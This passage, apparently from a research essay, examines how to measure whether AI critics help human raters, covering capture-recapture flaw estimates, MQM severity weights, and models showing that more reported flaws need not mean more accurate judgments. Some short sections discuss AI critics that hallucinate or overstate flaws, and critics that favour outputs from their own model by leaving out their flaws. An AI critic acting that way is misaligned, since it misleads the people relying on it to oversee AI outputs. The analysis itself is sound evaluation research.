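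Researchers can estimate that share without planting flaws by checking how much independent raters' lists overlap. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many animals in a second catch have marks. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on people looking for defects in software documents.

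Suppose one rater finds 12 real flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second rater found half of the first rater's flaws. If that rater also found half of all the flaws, there must be 20 in total:

total flaws = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the two raters found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so we would estimate that 4 remain. For small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which also works when the lists don't overlap. In our example it gives (13 × 11) ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4 flaws in total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies Chapman's version to links between mathematical results.

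The simple formula assumes that both raters examine the same version of the work, that they work independently and that each rater is equally likely to find any of the flaws. The last assumption is rarely true. If some flaws are obvious, both raters will find them, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low.

An AI critic can make this underestimate much worse by pointing both raters to the same flaws. Suppose a text has 20 flaws and the critic lists 10 of them. Two assisted raters each report 90% of the listed flaws and 10% of the others. On average, each rater finds 10 flaws, 8.2 of which the other also finds, so the formula estimates a total of 12.2 (10 × 10 / 8.2). Together the raters have found 11.8 different flaws, so the text appears almost fully checked, although about 8 flaws remain. Estimates should therefore come from raters who have not seen the same suggestions. Using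 two AI critics as the raters is also risky if they tend to find the same flaws.

False reports cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If each rater in the first example also lists two hallucinated flaws, all different, the estimate rises from 20 to (14 × 12) ÷ 6 = 28. Ecologists have a similar problem when a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like a new one that nobody ever catches again. The estimate also changes with the matching rule. If a looser rule finds 7 matches instead of 6, the estimate falls from 20 to about 17. Researchers therefore have to validate and match the flaws before they can estimate how many the raters missed.

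Planted flaws can also be used to estimate the total number of real ones. Briand and colleagues recount that Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that testers look for real and planted defects together. If they find 60% of the planted defects, they have presumably found about 60% of the real ones. By this reasoning, the 263 confirmed mistakes in *To Err Is Human* would be 60% of about 438 (our calculation). The method works only if planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. Critics objected that planted defects were much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low. The inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study were harder for people to find, so they would make an estimate for human reviewers too high.

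Briand and colleagues tested several capture-recapture models on inspections by software professionals at NASA, using documents with a known number of defects. The models usually underestimated that number, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best model was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the best models had typical errors of 5% to 16%. These models allowed for some defects being easier to find than others.

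Briand and colleagues recommended one of these models, which uses a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different flaws found and adds a correction for those that only one rater found:

total flaws = different flaws found + flaws found by only one rater × (number of raters − 1) ÷ number of raters.

If four raters find 16 different flaws and 8 are on only one list, the estimated total is 16 + 8 × 3 ÷ 4 = 22. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the same model, but that the field still needed experience from practical use. The 2022 summary experiment had only one rater per answer in each condition, so it could not have used this method to estimate how many flaws the assisted raters missed.

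## How should severity change the count?

After removing duplicates and false reports, researchers must still decide how much each remaining flaw matters. McAleese and colleagues give the example of two reviews of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes two minor complaints. If both complaints are true, the second review reports twice as many real flaws, yet the first may be more useful.

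### Three ways to combine flaws

The simplest method is to count all flaws equally. This works well when the flaws are alike, as in the proofreading test by Ho and colleagues, where every flaw was a spelling error. It also suits an editor who will correct every flaw and spends about the same time on each.

Researchers can instead judge the work by its worst flaw, which makes sense when a single error can ruin it. If one step of a proof is invalid and nobody can repair it, the theorem remains unproved even if the other steps are good. Saunders and colleagues also gave their models artificial tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers, where one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong. Many programs are similar. A function that sometimes deletes the wrong file is unusable even if the rest of its code is tidy.

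Severity weights are a compromise between counting all flaws equally and scoring only the worst one. Each flaw gets a number based on how serious it is, and the score is the sum of these numbers. This suits summaries and translations, which many small flaws can weaken. A summary with ten minor omissions is worse than a summary with one, but they get the same score under the worst-flaw rule. Weights work badly for a proof, because if a serious error counts for 5 and a typing error for 1, six typing errors outweigh an invalid step.

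Saunders and colleagues used the worst-flaw rule to choose between answers. Their model wrote two answers to a question and a critique of each. A person then judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe they were, and the answer with the less severe critique won. Answers chosen this way were better on average than the model's ordinary answers. The method worked even better when the person saw eight critiques of each answer and judged the answer by its most severe valid critique.

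However, having more answers to choose from did not reliably help. With one critique per answer, picking the best of four answers beat picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight was possibly worse than the best of four, though the results were noisy. Any decline may have occurred because a larger group is more likely to include an answer that wins only because the critic missed its worst flaw. Under this rule, a single missed flaw can reverse the verdict, and so can a single false critique that a rater calls critical.

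### The scales in use

The 2022 summary study used four severity levels: Minor, Medium, Major and Critical. Saunders and colleagues intended each level to be about twice as severe as the last, which implies weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They reported how many critiques raters wrote at each level rather than a weighted total.

Weighted totals are common in translation research, where the usual MQM weights are 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) defines a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important place. A minor error is noticeable or makes the text less clear or appealing, but doesn't mislead the reader. Raters can also mark personal preferences as neutral, with a weight of 0.

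The weight of 5 for major errors comes from the same study. Freitag and colleagues report that the MQM standard recommended weights of 1 for minor, 10 for major and 100 for critical errors. They kept the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was under each. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

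This is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking translation systems, but it doesn't measure how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one. There is also no particular reason to think 5 is the right weight for comparing assisted and unassisted raters.

Freitag and colleagues made two exceptions. Minor punctuation errors count for 0.1, because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. A passage too garbled for raters to separate its errors gets 25. Since raters could mark no more than five errors per segment (one or more sentences), 25 is also the worst possible score. A critic that helped a rater find a sixth major error would therefore not change the segment's score.

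They left out the critical level because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. Others have kept it, with different weights. *LQM* (2026), which presents a scoring method for machine translation, gives a critical error 25 points. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, also uses 25 by default for its highest level, which it calls "severe". *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives a critical error 10 points.

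| Scale | Minor | Medium | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 summary study (implied) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Older MQM recommendation | 1 | | 10 | 100 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | | 5 | Not used |
| *LQM* and the MQM tutorial | 1 | | 5 | 25 |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 1 | | 5 | 10 |

All the scales except the first are presented as at least partly based on MQM, yet a critical error can count 2, 5 or 10 times as much as a major one. The 2024 paper with the weight of 10 compared its weights with three other sets and found that its own gave the most stable ranking. But the correlation it used to measure stability was only 0.27 for its own weights and about 0.05 for the other sets, where 1 would be perfect, so the comparison is weak support for any of them.

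### Objections to fixed formulas

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) object that the usual MQM penalty grows with the length of the text. A passage with two major errors gets 10 penalty points. Repeating the passage doubles the penalty to 20, although the translation is no worse.

Dividing by length solves this problem. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, calculates penalty points per 100 words. *LQM* uses this formula:

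score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words), with a minimum of 0.

A 100-word translation with one critical and one major error scores 70. A 20-word translation with one critical error scores 0, so further errors can't lower its score (our calculations). On short texts, the weighted score can therefore behave like the worst-flaw rule. Length matters less when researchers compare assisted and unassisted raters, because both groups evaluate the same texts. But long texts still dominate the average penalty unless it is corrected for length.

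A formula can also count one mistake twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb for entering data. That verb takes a different auxiliary from the correct verb, so the rater marked two errors. Double counting distorts the score more with weights, since a repeated major error adds five points and a repeated minor error only one.

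Kocmi and colleagues also asked raters for an overall score from 0 to 100 after they had marked the errors. They ranked the translation systems once by these scores and once by scores calculated from the same raters' error marks. The ranking from the raters' own scores agreed better with an earlier evaluation by experienced professionals, even though that evaluation used MQM's error-based scoring. Raters may consider things that a formula leaves out, such as whether two errors make each other worse.

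Another objection is that the harm an error does depends on what the text is for. According to *Preliminary Stage*, the same error can be critical in one project and minor in another, so MQM has no universal set of weights. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) write that scoring systems nobody could adapt confused the translation industry and led companies to keep inventing new ones. Under current MQM practice, each organization can set its own weights.

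Adding up penalties also assumes that errors matter equally wherever they occur and however many there are. A typical formula gives the same score to 5 minor errors in 500 words and 100 in 10,000, but according to the tutorial, readers tolerate fewer errors per word as a text gets longer.

These objections about length, double counting and context also apply to a plain flaw count, which is a fixed formula that gives every flaw a weight of 1, and a plain count ignores severity as well.

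### The 2022 results by severity and type

In the 2022 study, minor critiques increased more than major or critical ones. By category, critiques about coverage increased more than those about accuracy, coherence (confusing or badly written text), or "other".

It is tempting to conclude that severity weights would shrink the famous 50%, but this doesn't necessarily follow. The weighted gain depends on how the average severity changes:

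ratio of weighted totals = ratio of flaw counts × (average weight with assistance ÷ average weight without).

If most of the unassisted critiques were minor, the number of minor critiques would increase the most even if every severity level grew by 50%. The weighted total would then grow by 50% too. It would grow by less only if the average weight per critique fell. The samples OpenAI published give each critique's severity, so it should be possible to calculate the weighted gain from them.

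The planted flaws are better evidence that the critic helped with serious problems. Their writers meant them to be severe, so the higher detection rate with assistance doesn't depend on the raters' judgments of severity.

The critic might have helped more if it had put the most serious flaws first. Saunders and colleagues suspected that its helpfulness scores, which decided the order, might favor nitpicks over severe flaws. They expected a model trained to predict severity to do better in a related test of telling honest answers from misleading ones.

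### How weights can shrink a gain

Suppose an unassisted rater finds one Major and one Minor flaw in a summary, and an assisted rater finds the same two flaws plus three more Minor ones.

| Method | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 2 | 5 | 150% more |
| Doubling weights (Minor 1, Major 4) | 5 | 8 | 60% more |
| Usual MQM weights (Minor 1, Major 5) | 6 | 9 | 50% more |
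| Older MQM weights (Minor 1, Major 10) | 11 | 14 | 27% more |
| Worst flaw | Major | Major | No change |

If *w* is the weight of a Major flaw, the unassisted list scores *w* + 1 and the assisted list scores *w* + 4, so the relative gain is 3 ÷ (*w* + 1). Counting all flaws equally sets *w* to 1. As *w* grows, the gain approaches zero, which is the gain under the worst-flaw rule here.

Researchers could get almost any gain between 0% and 150% by choosing *w* after seeing the results, so they should fix the weights in advance, as they should the matching rule. They should also publish the number of flaws at each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

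The three extra flaws could change the verdict if the evaluation ends in a pass or a fail, as MQM evaluations often do. Suppose a text fails if it has more than 8 penalty points under the usual MQM weights. The text gets 6 points and passes on the unassisted rater's list, but gets 9 and fails on the assisted rater's list. With a limit of 5 or 10 points, both lists would lead to the same verdict.

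### How weights can enlarge a gain

The opposite happened in the 2024 translation study by Zouhar and colleagues. The assisted raters, who started from a machine's marks, also labeled a larger share of errors as major. The first two rows below come from the study, and we calculated the rest.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 3.6 |
| Share marked as major | 37% | 46% | |
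| Average MQM weight per span | 2.48 | 2.84 | 1.15 |
| MQM penalty points per segment | 1.12 | 4.63 | 4.1 |

With a weight of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, the average weight for unassisted raters is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 5 = 2.48. The penalty is this average times the number of spans. Assisted raters marked about 3.1 times as many minor errors and 4.5 times as many major ones, so weighting raises the gain from 3.6-fold to 4.1-fold.

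The higher share of major errors could mean that the machine was good at finding serious errors, or that its labels influenced the raters. The machine had labelled 45% of its own marks major, close to the assisted raters' 46%. Kocmi and colleagues give figures for four groups of unassisted raters who evaluated translations from the same collection. These groups marked between 0.45 and 3.37 errors per segment, but all of them called between 32% and 37% of the errors major. The assisted raters' share is well above that range, which suggests that they may have followed the machine's labels.

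But the raters didn't seem to think those labels were too severe. They changed the severity in about 12% of cases, and 60% of those changes were increases. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to judge the severity of all the marked errors without knowing who had marked them.

### Who should assign the severity?

A critic's wording can make a small problem sound serious. CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" program included the real flaw, along with warnings that opening files in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions" and that printing error messages could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the severity of these other issues. The flaw count is 3 however the comments are rated, but the MQM penalty would be 15 points if a rater accepted all three as major and 7 if the rater accepted one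 as major and two as minor.

Raters may also leave a suggested severity unchanged. Riley and colleagues labeled all their deliberately false marks as major, which counts for five points. Raters deleted most of these marks, but the ones they left unchanged still added an average of 0.64 points per false mark inserted for Chinese–English and 1.24 for English–German (our calculation). On average, a false mark labeled major therefore affected the score about as much as a real minor error.

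People working without a critic can also be too severe. For the second summary about Mike, the assisted and unassisted raters have equal flaw counts, but the unassisted rater called the narrator's running a major flaw. Because of that one debatable label, the doubling weights give the unassisted rater a score of 4 and the assisted rater a score of 1, a 75% drop.

Lommel and colleagues argue that trained linguists disagree about severity because of ambiguity in language, not incompetence. Agreement improves with training and on larger samples. Researchers should therefore have at least two people judge severity, and shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the weighted score of a single sentence.

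These judges should not know whether a report came from an assisted rater or what severity the rater or critic gave the flaw. An alarming tone can still influence them, so it would help to have someone else restate each flaw in neutral words first. The judges also need to know what the work is for, since that affects how much harm a flaw can do.

If a study must rely on the raters' own labels, researchers can compare how assisted and unassisted raters labeled the flaws that both groups found. Suppose assisted raters call these shared flaws major 60% of the time and unassisted raters 40% of the time. Part of the weighted gain would then come from harsher labels for the same flaws.

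## Why can raters find more flaws and still judge no more accurately?

A rater can report only real flaws, list each one once, label its severity correctly and still prefer the worse of two answers. The overall judgment depends on which flaws the rater finds, which answer each one is in and how the rater combines them, and the flaw count measures none of this.

### What accuracy means for a score, a verdict and a choice

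When a rater gives an absolute score, such as 5 out of 7, accuracy means being close to a reference score, usually one from experts. A rater who scores everything two points too low is inaccurate even if they rank the answers perfectly. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade students' mathematics, absolute scores matter most for uses such as grading and feedback, while comparisons between answers are central to collecting preferences.

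When raters pass or fail programs, accuracy is the share of their verdicts that are correct. It can stay the same even when raters catch more bad programs. Suppose there are 50 good and 50 bad programs. Unassisted raters fail 20 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones, so 65 of their 100 verdicts are correct. With a critic, they fail 30 bad ones and 15 good ones, and 65 verdicts are still correct. They catch more bad programs only because they fail more programs of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes (the criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a change in either can alter the detection rate, so researchers also need to know the false alarm rate.

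When a rater chooses between two answers, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the better one, and guessing gets 50%. Only the difference between the answers matters. If the rater sees no difference, it is fair to count the pair as half right, as Landesberg (2026) does for AI judges in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

The three measures can give different results for the same ratings. In this invented example, answer A deserves 6 out of 7, answer B deserves 4, and an answer needs at least 5 to pass.

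| Scores for A and B | Average error | Correct verdicts | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 (unassisted) | 1 point | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| 6 and 4 (one point lower) | 0 points | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 4 and 2 (three points lower) | 2 points | 1 of 2 | Yes |

Here, a critic that made raters a little stricter would improve their scores and verdicts, but one that made them much stricter would worsen their scores. Neither critic would change the raters' choice.

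### Six ways to find more flaws without judging better

The simplest problem is that raters accept false flaws. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B gives a wrong date. If the AI critic falsely claims that A gets a name wrong and the rater believes it, the two answers look equally bad. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes automation bias as a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. It also raises the concern, not yet directly tested, that fluent and confident AI text makes this bias more likely.

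False flaws reduce raters' accuracy most when they fall mainly on good answers. A critic that always fills its list tends to cause this. If it has to name four flaws, it gives one false flaw to an answer with three real ones and four to a perfect answer. A rater who accepts them all then counts four flaws in each answer and can't use the counts to tell which is better.

Real flaws may not help either, if the critic adds them equally to good and bad answers. Without a critic, a rater reports one flaw in A and two in B. With a critic, the rater reports three in A and four in B, gives both a lower score and still prefers A. Landesberg's analysis splits each score into two parts:

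score = average for all answers to the same question + this answer's difference from that average.

Only the second part affects which answer wins. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI evaluators, whose scores shifted considerably between languages while their accuracy in choosing between answers stayed about the same.

Finding the same number of extra flaws in both answers can even make a rater less accurate when the scale has a lowest score. If a rater finds so much wrong with both answers that each gets 1 out of 7, the difference between their scores disappears and the rater has to guess. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge who gives all four the same score has to pick at random, which yields an average quality of about 0.74 instead of the 0.90 of the best answer.

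Raters can also let several minor flaws outweigh a decisive one. Suppose answer A cites a court case that doesn't exist, and answer B has three clumsy sentences. An unassisted rater notices only the invented case and picks B. With the critic's help, the rater reports all four flaws and picks A because it has fewer.

Severity weights would prevent this mistake if the rater added them up, but people sometimes average evidence instead. If an answer has one flaw of severity 8 and three of severity 1, the total is 11 and the average is 2.75. A rater who adds will think worse of the answer after reading about the three small flaws, while a rater who averages will think better of it. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes it as a loss of confidence in a conclusion when weak supporting evidence is added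 to strong evidence. In experiments on public projects and health checks, Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found both patterns. Clearly weak arguments made a strong one less persuasive, but moderately strong arguments made it more persuasive. Critiques of an answer may work differently from arguments for a new railroad line, but a long list of trivial complaints could plausibly make a serious one seem less serious.

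Many additional flaws don't change the verdict because it was already right. Suppose a rater fails a program because it deletes the wrong file, and the critic then points out two more bugs. The flaw count triples, but the program still fails. If unassisted raters judge 90% of items correctly, a critic can improve their accuracy only on the other 10%, however many flaws it reveals in the items they already judge correctly.

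A critic can also miss the decisive flaw and draw the rater's attention away from it. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains a wrong dose and three spelling mistakes. The critic lists only the spelling mistakes, and the rater agrees that they are flaws but never checks the dose.

We can calculate how often a critic must list the decisive flaw to avoid this. Suppose raters working alone find that flaw 40% of the time. With a critic, they find it 90% of the time when the critic lists it, but only 10% of the time when it doesn't. A critic that lists the flaw in 30% of cases then lowers the detection rate from 40% to 34% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%). To improve detection, it has to list the flaw in more than 37.5% of cases. Even below that threshold, its other suggestions can raise the flaw count by any amount.

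Something like this happens in breast cancer screening. *The message matters* cites earlier experiments in which readers missed more cancers when detection software failed to mark them than when they had no software. This can happen even if the reader doesn't stop early. In an early test described in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on X-rays with one. A rater may keep reading but look mostly for the kind of flaw the critic suggested.

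Raters who see the same list of flaws may also agree more without being more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who worked from the same AI critique of a conference submission rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove anything, but they could be so close together because all four people saw the same selection of issues.

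Finally, the critic may report a smaller share of the flaws in outputs like its own. Suppose two answers have two flaws each, and the critic's own model wrote one of them. The critic lists both flaws in the other model's answer but only one in its own model's answer, so the rater prefers the answer from the critic's model.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this leniency in AI judges that decided whether an answer met specific requirements. Among requirements that the answers had failed, they divided the share a judge wrongly passed in its own answers by the share it wrongly passed in answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and some judges' ratios were above 1.5. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes most of the self-preference measured in earlier work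 to judges' uncertainty. Both papers studied AI judges and didn't measure how often a critic leaves out its own model's flaws when it writes a list for a person. Such omissions would mislead a rater whether they came from favoritism or from a gap in the model's knowledge.

### A simple model of choosing between two answers

A small calculation shows how false flaws can cancel out the benefit of finding more real ones. All the figures are our own.

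A good answer has one flaw and a bad answer has two. Raters find each flaw with probability *p* and also report an average of *f* false flaws per answer. They prefer the answer with fewer reported flaws and flip a coin if the counts are equal. On average, they report *p* + *f* flaws in the good answer and 2*p* + *f* in the bad one.

The actual number of reports varies around these averages. We assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. If the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* reports is

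P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

Without a critic, let *p* be 0.3 and *f* be 0.1. The good answer then gets 0.4 reports on average, and the bad one gets 0.7. The bad answer gets more reports in 38.11% of pairs, and the two answers tie in 43.28%. The rater chooses correctly in half of the ties, and therefore in 38.11% + 21.64% = 59.75% of all pairs.

Now compare two critics that both raise *p* to 0.45. One leads raters to accept many false flaws and the other does not.

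| Condition | *p* | *f* | Reports per answer | Precision | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 82% | 59.8% |
| Critic with many false flaws | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2.18 | 31% | 58.3% |
| Critic with few false flaws | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 87% | 62.9% |

With the first critic, raters report about four times as many flaws as they do alone and find 50% more real ones, but they choose slightly less accurately. With the second critic, they report far fewer flaws than with the first and choose most accurately.

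The reason is that false flaws are equally common in both answers. They cancel out of the average difference, which is (2*p* + *f*) − (*p* + *f*) = *p*. But in any particular pair, one answer may happen to get more false flaws than the other, and this can outweigh the real difference. For Poisson counts, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two averages, or 3*p* + 2*f*. We can therefore compare the real difference with the typical random variation:

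*p* ÷ √(3*p* + 2*f*).

This ratio is 0.29 without a critic, 0.22 with a critic that reports many false flaws, and 0.36 with one that reports few. It rises when raters find more real flaws and falls when they accept more false ones.

False flaws also make raters more decisive. The two answers tie in 43% of pairs without a critic, but in only 19% with the critic that causes many false reports. When raters see a difference, they are right 67% of the time without a critic and 60% with this one. A study that measured how often raters had a clear preference would find an improvement.

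At *p* = 0.45, the critic's benefit disappears when *f* reaches about 0.85. Raters then report nearly three times as many flaws as they do without a critic but judge no more accurately, and their precision falls from 82% to 44%. Precision fell much less in the 2022 check of misleading answers, so the model shows what could happen and is not an estimate of that critic's effect.

A Poisson distribution allows a rater to report the same flaw twice, but the result doesn't depend on this simplification. If we allow only one report of each real flaw, the rates of correct choices become 61.0%, 59.2% and 65.9%, in the same order as in the table.

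The model can also represent a critic that is lenient toward the bad answer. Suppose *f* stays at 0.1, and the critic raises *p* to 0.6 for the good answer but leaves it at 0.3 for the bad one. Raters now report an average of 0.7 flaws in each, so their choice is no better than a coin flip. Yet across both answers, recall has risen from 30% to 40% and precision from 82% to 86%. So even recall and precision can improve while judgments get worse, if the critic helps more with one answer than the other.

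### When a higher count does mean better judgments

The number of flaws found is a good proxy for accurate judgment when the additional reports are as reliable as the earlier ones, the flaws matter for the verdict, and the rater weighs them properly.

If *p* again rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and *f* rises in proportion, from 0.1 to 0.15, precision stays at 82%. Raters report 50% more flaws, but correct choices rise by only 2.8 percentage points, from 59.8% to 62.6%.

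It would also be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 4,600 pairs per condition, but only about 150 answers per condition to detect the rise in the count. Both figures are our calculations and treat all ratings as independent. This difference in sample size is the best argument for counting flaws. Researchers who are developing a critic and want to compare many versions can't collect thousands of choices for each one, so they can reasonably use the count for quick tests as long as they occasionally confirm that precision has held up.

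Precision has to be stable for good and bad answers separately, because average precision can stay stable even when a critic reports nonexistent flaws mainly in good answers. Recall should also improve by a similar amount for both.

Finding more flaws helps raters judge answers more accurately only if worse answers have more of the flaws that raters report, or more serious ones. This is nearly guaranteed for spelling errors in a proofreading test, but much less certain for details missing from a summary.

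Weighing flaws correctly is harder than it sounds, especially for absolute scores. Suppose raters usually notice half of the flaws in an answer and deduct two points for each, when the correct deduction is one. If an answer has four flaws, they notice two and deduct four points, which is the correct total. If a perfect critic then shows them all four, they deduct eight points, so their score is less accurate even though every flaw is real and they missed none. Raters who have learned to compensate for what they overlook need to relearn their scale when they get a critic, and a fixed pass/fail threshold may also need to change.

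### A list of flaws can help with repairs

Some people find a list of flaws useful in itself. For example, an editor who is going to correct a summary anyway benefits from every real flaw the critic lists, even if the summary would have received the same pass or fail verdict without the critic.

In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model describes the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. According to a critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer places the kingdom in Minecraft. Unlike a score of 4 out of 7, the critique shows a writer what to change.

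The researchers also tested whether critiques improved their models' revisions. The larger models improved their answers, and critiques helped more than asking for a revision without one, but only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Generating eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

A list of flaws can help a paper's author more than it helps someone judging the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors and suggesting improvements, but also thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues. An author can fix a minor issue quickly, but someone deciding whether to accept the paper has to avoid giving it too much weight.

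False flaws are still a problem when people repair answers, and may do more harm there than when people choose between answers. If a false critique lowers the scores of two answers equally, the choice between them doesn't change. But an editor who believes a correct date is wrong will replace it with an incorrect one.

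## What happened when studies measured overall judgments as well?

Assistance made judgments more accurate in some studies but not in others, and few studies measured both flaws and judgments on the same items. The clearest improvement was in a study of court cases, where assisted reviewers decided more accurately and caught more real defects, although they reported fewer defects in total. In a study of translations, assisted raters marked planted errors more often but were less likely to give the damaged translation the lower score.

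### Lower ratings without an answer key

In the 2022 summary experiment, assisted raters reported flaws in 78% of the model-written answers and unassisted raters in 54%. The average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with assistance and 5.6 without. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the extra critiques went with "a different subjective sense of quality". That wording is careful because nobody knew what ratings the answers deserved, so the lower average could have been either more or less accurate.

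Verdicts on whether an answer has any flaws raise the same problem. With assistance, raters judged 24 more of every 100 answers to be flawed. By our reasoning, the verdicts became more accurate overall only if more than 12 of those 24 additional "flawed" verdicts were correct. Some were probably wrong. If 30 of the 100 answers really had no flaws, roughly what raters found for the best models elsewhere in the paper, assisted raters must have wrongly judged at least 8 of those 30 to be flawed.

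The experiment allows a better test, because each question had both an honest and a misleading answer. If assistance helped, it should have widened the average gap between the two answers' ratings. Anyone could calculate this gap from the released data.

Saunders and colleagues used pairs like these to compare two ways for their model to pick the honest answer. One used the model's direct estimate of whether each answer had flaws, and the other used the helpfulness score of the best critique it had written of each answer. Choosing by the critiques was always less accurate, however many the model wrote, possibly because of the helpfulness score's suspected bias toward nitpicks.

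### A group of five raters as the answer key

The same team first tried a comparison task, which they later abandoned. Raters chose between answers, with or without critiques to help them, and the researchers checked their choices against those of groups of five unassisted people, which served as a rough answer key. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate. With critiques written by the model, the improvements were small and within the noise. Assistance also made the comparisons faster.

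The result for human-written critiques is encouraging because it shows that a good critique can help people make better choices as well as find more flaws. The model's critiques were less helpful than human ones in a separate test, so their smaller effect is unsurprising.

However, the majority of a group of five is sometimes wrong, so measuring raters against it makes real gains harder to detect. Suppose each person picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five is right 84% of the time. If a critic raises one rater's true accuracy from 70% to 75%, that rater's agreement with the group rises only from 63.5% to 66.9%. The measured gain is 3.4 points instead of 5, so a study needs more than twice as many ratings to detect it (our calculations).

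People's errors are probably not independent, which makes the problem worse. If all five people overlook a subtle flaw and a critic reveals it, the answer key counts the assisted rater's correct choice as a mistake. In *EduPanel*, the study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, the narration in a video about meiosis placed DNA replication in Prophase I, although it happens earlier, in interphase. The AI system flagged this error, but all twelve experts, who had watched the video without its help, accepted the explanation as essentially correct. An answer key based on their votes would have treated the correct objection as a false alarm.

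### Picking the program that works

The correct answer is more certain in programming contests, because a test suite shows which program works. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT write many solutions to difficult contest problems and formed pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had up to 20 minutes to pick the working program, without running any code. Some saw an AI critique of each program.

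The critiques did not help significantly. The results showed a small gain, but it could have been chance.

This result is weaker evidence against critics than it may seem. The researchers did not report how many bugs the contractors noticed in this test, so we can't tell from the result whether contractors found more bugs and still chose badly. McAleese and colleagues thought the critics had failed to spot the bugs. The problems were hard enough that ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

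The contest test also differed from the main CriticGPT study, in which assisted reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews. Reviewers in the main study had more time and could run the code. The contest test used an early critic without the search method that later produced longer and better reviews, so its result applies to an early 2024-era critic on problems that were too hard for it. The researchers expected the same setup to become more useful as critics improved.

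### Translations with errors already marked

The translation study by Zouhar and colleagues collected both error marks and overall scores for the same texts. Professional translators, all native speakers of German, evaluated 13 German versions of each English text. A person wrote one version, and translation systems produced the other 12. Each version had 207 segments, which averaged 18 words.

In the assisted condition, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors but did not suggest a score. Raters could remove, change or add marks, and then scored the segment from 0 to 100. Unassisted raters started with an unmarked translation.

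Assisted raters ended up with 1.63 error spans per segment and an average score of 76.7, compared with 0.45 spans and a score of 81.8 for unassisted raters. As in the 2022 experiment, more reported flaws went with lower ratings, but the averages alone don't show which ratings were better.

The study also included a test with a known answer. For every 100 segments, the researchers damaged 12 translations, for example by changing "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Each rater evaluated both the original and the damaged version, mixed in with other segments. The machine's marks never covered the damage, so assisted raters had to notice it themselves.

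| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version got more error marks than the original | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version got a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |
| Average score of the original | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

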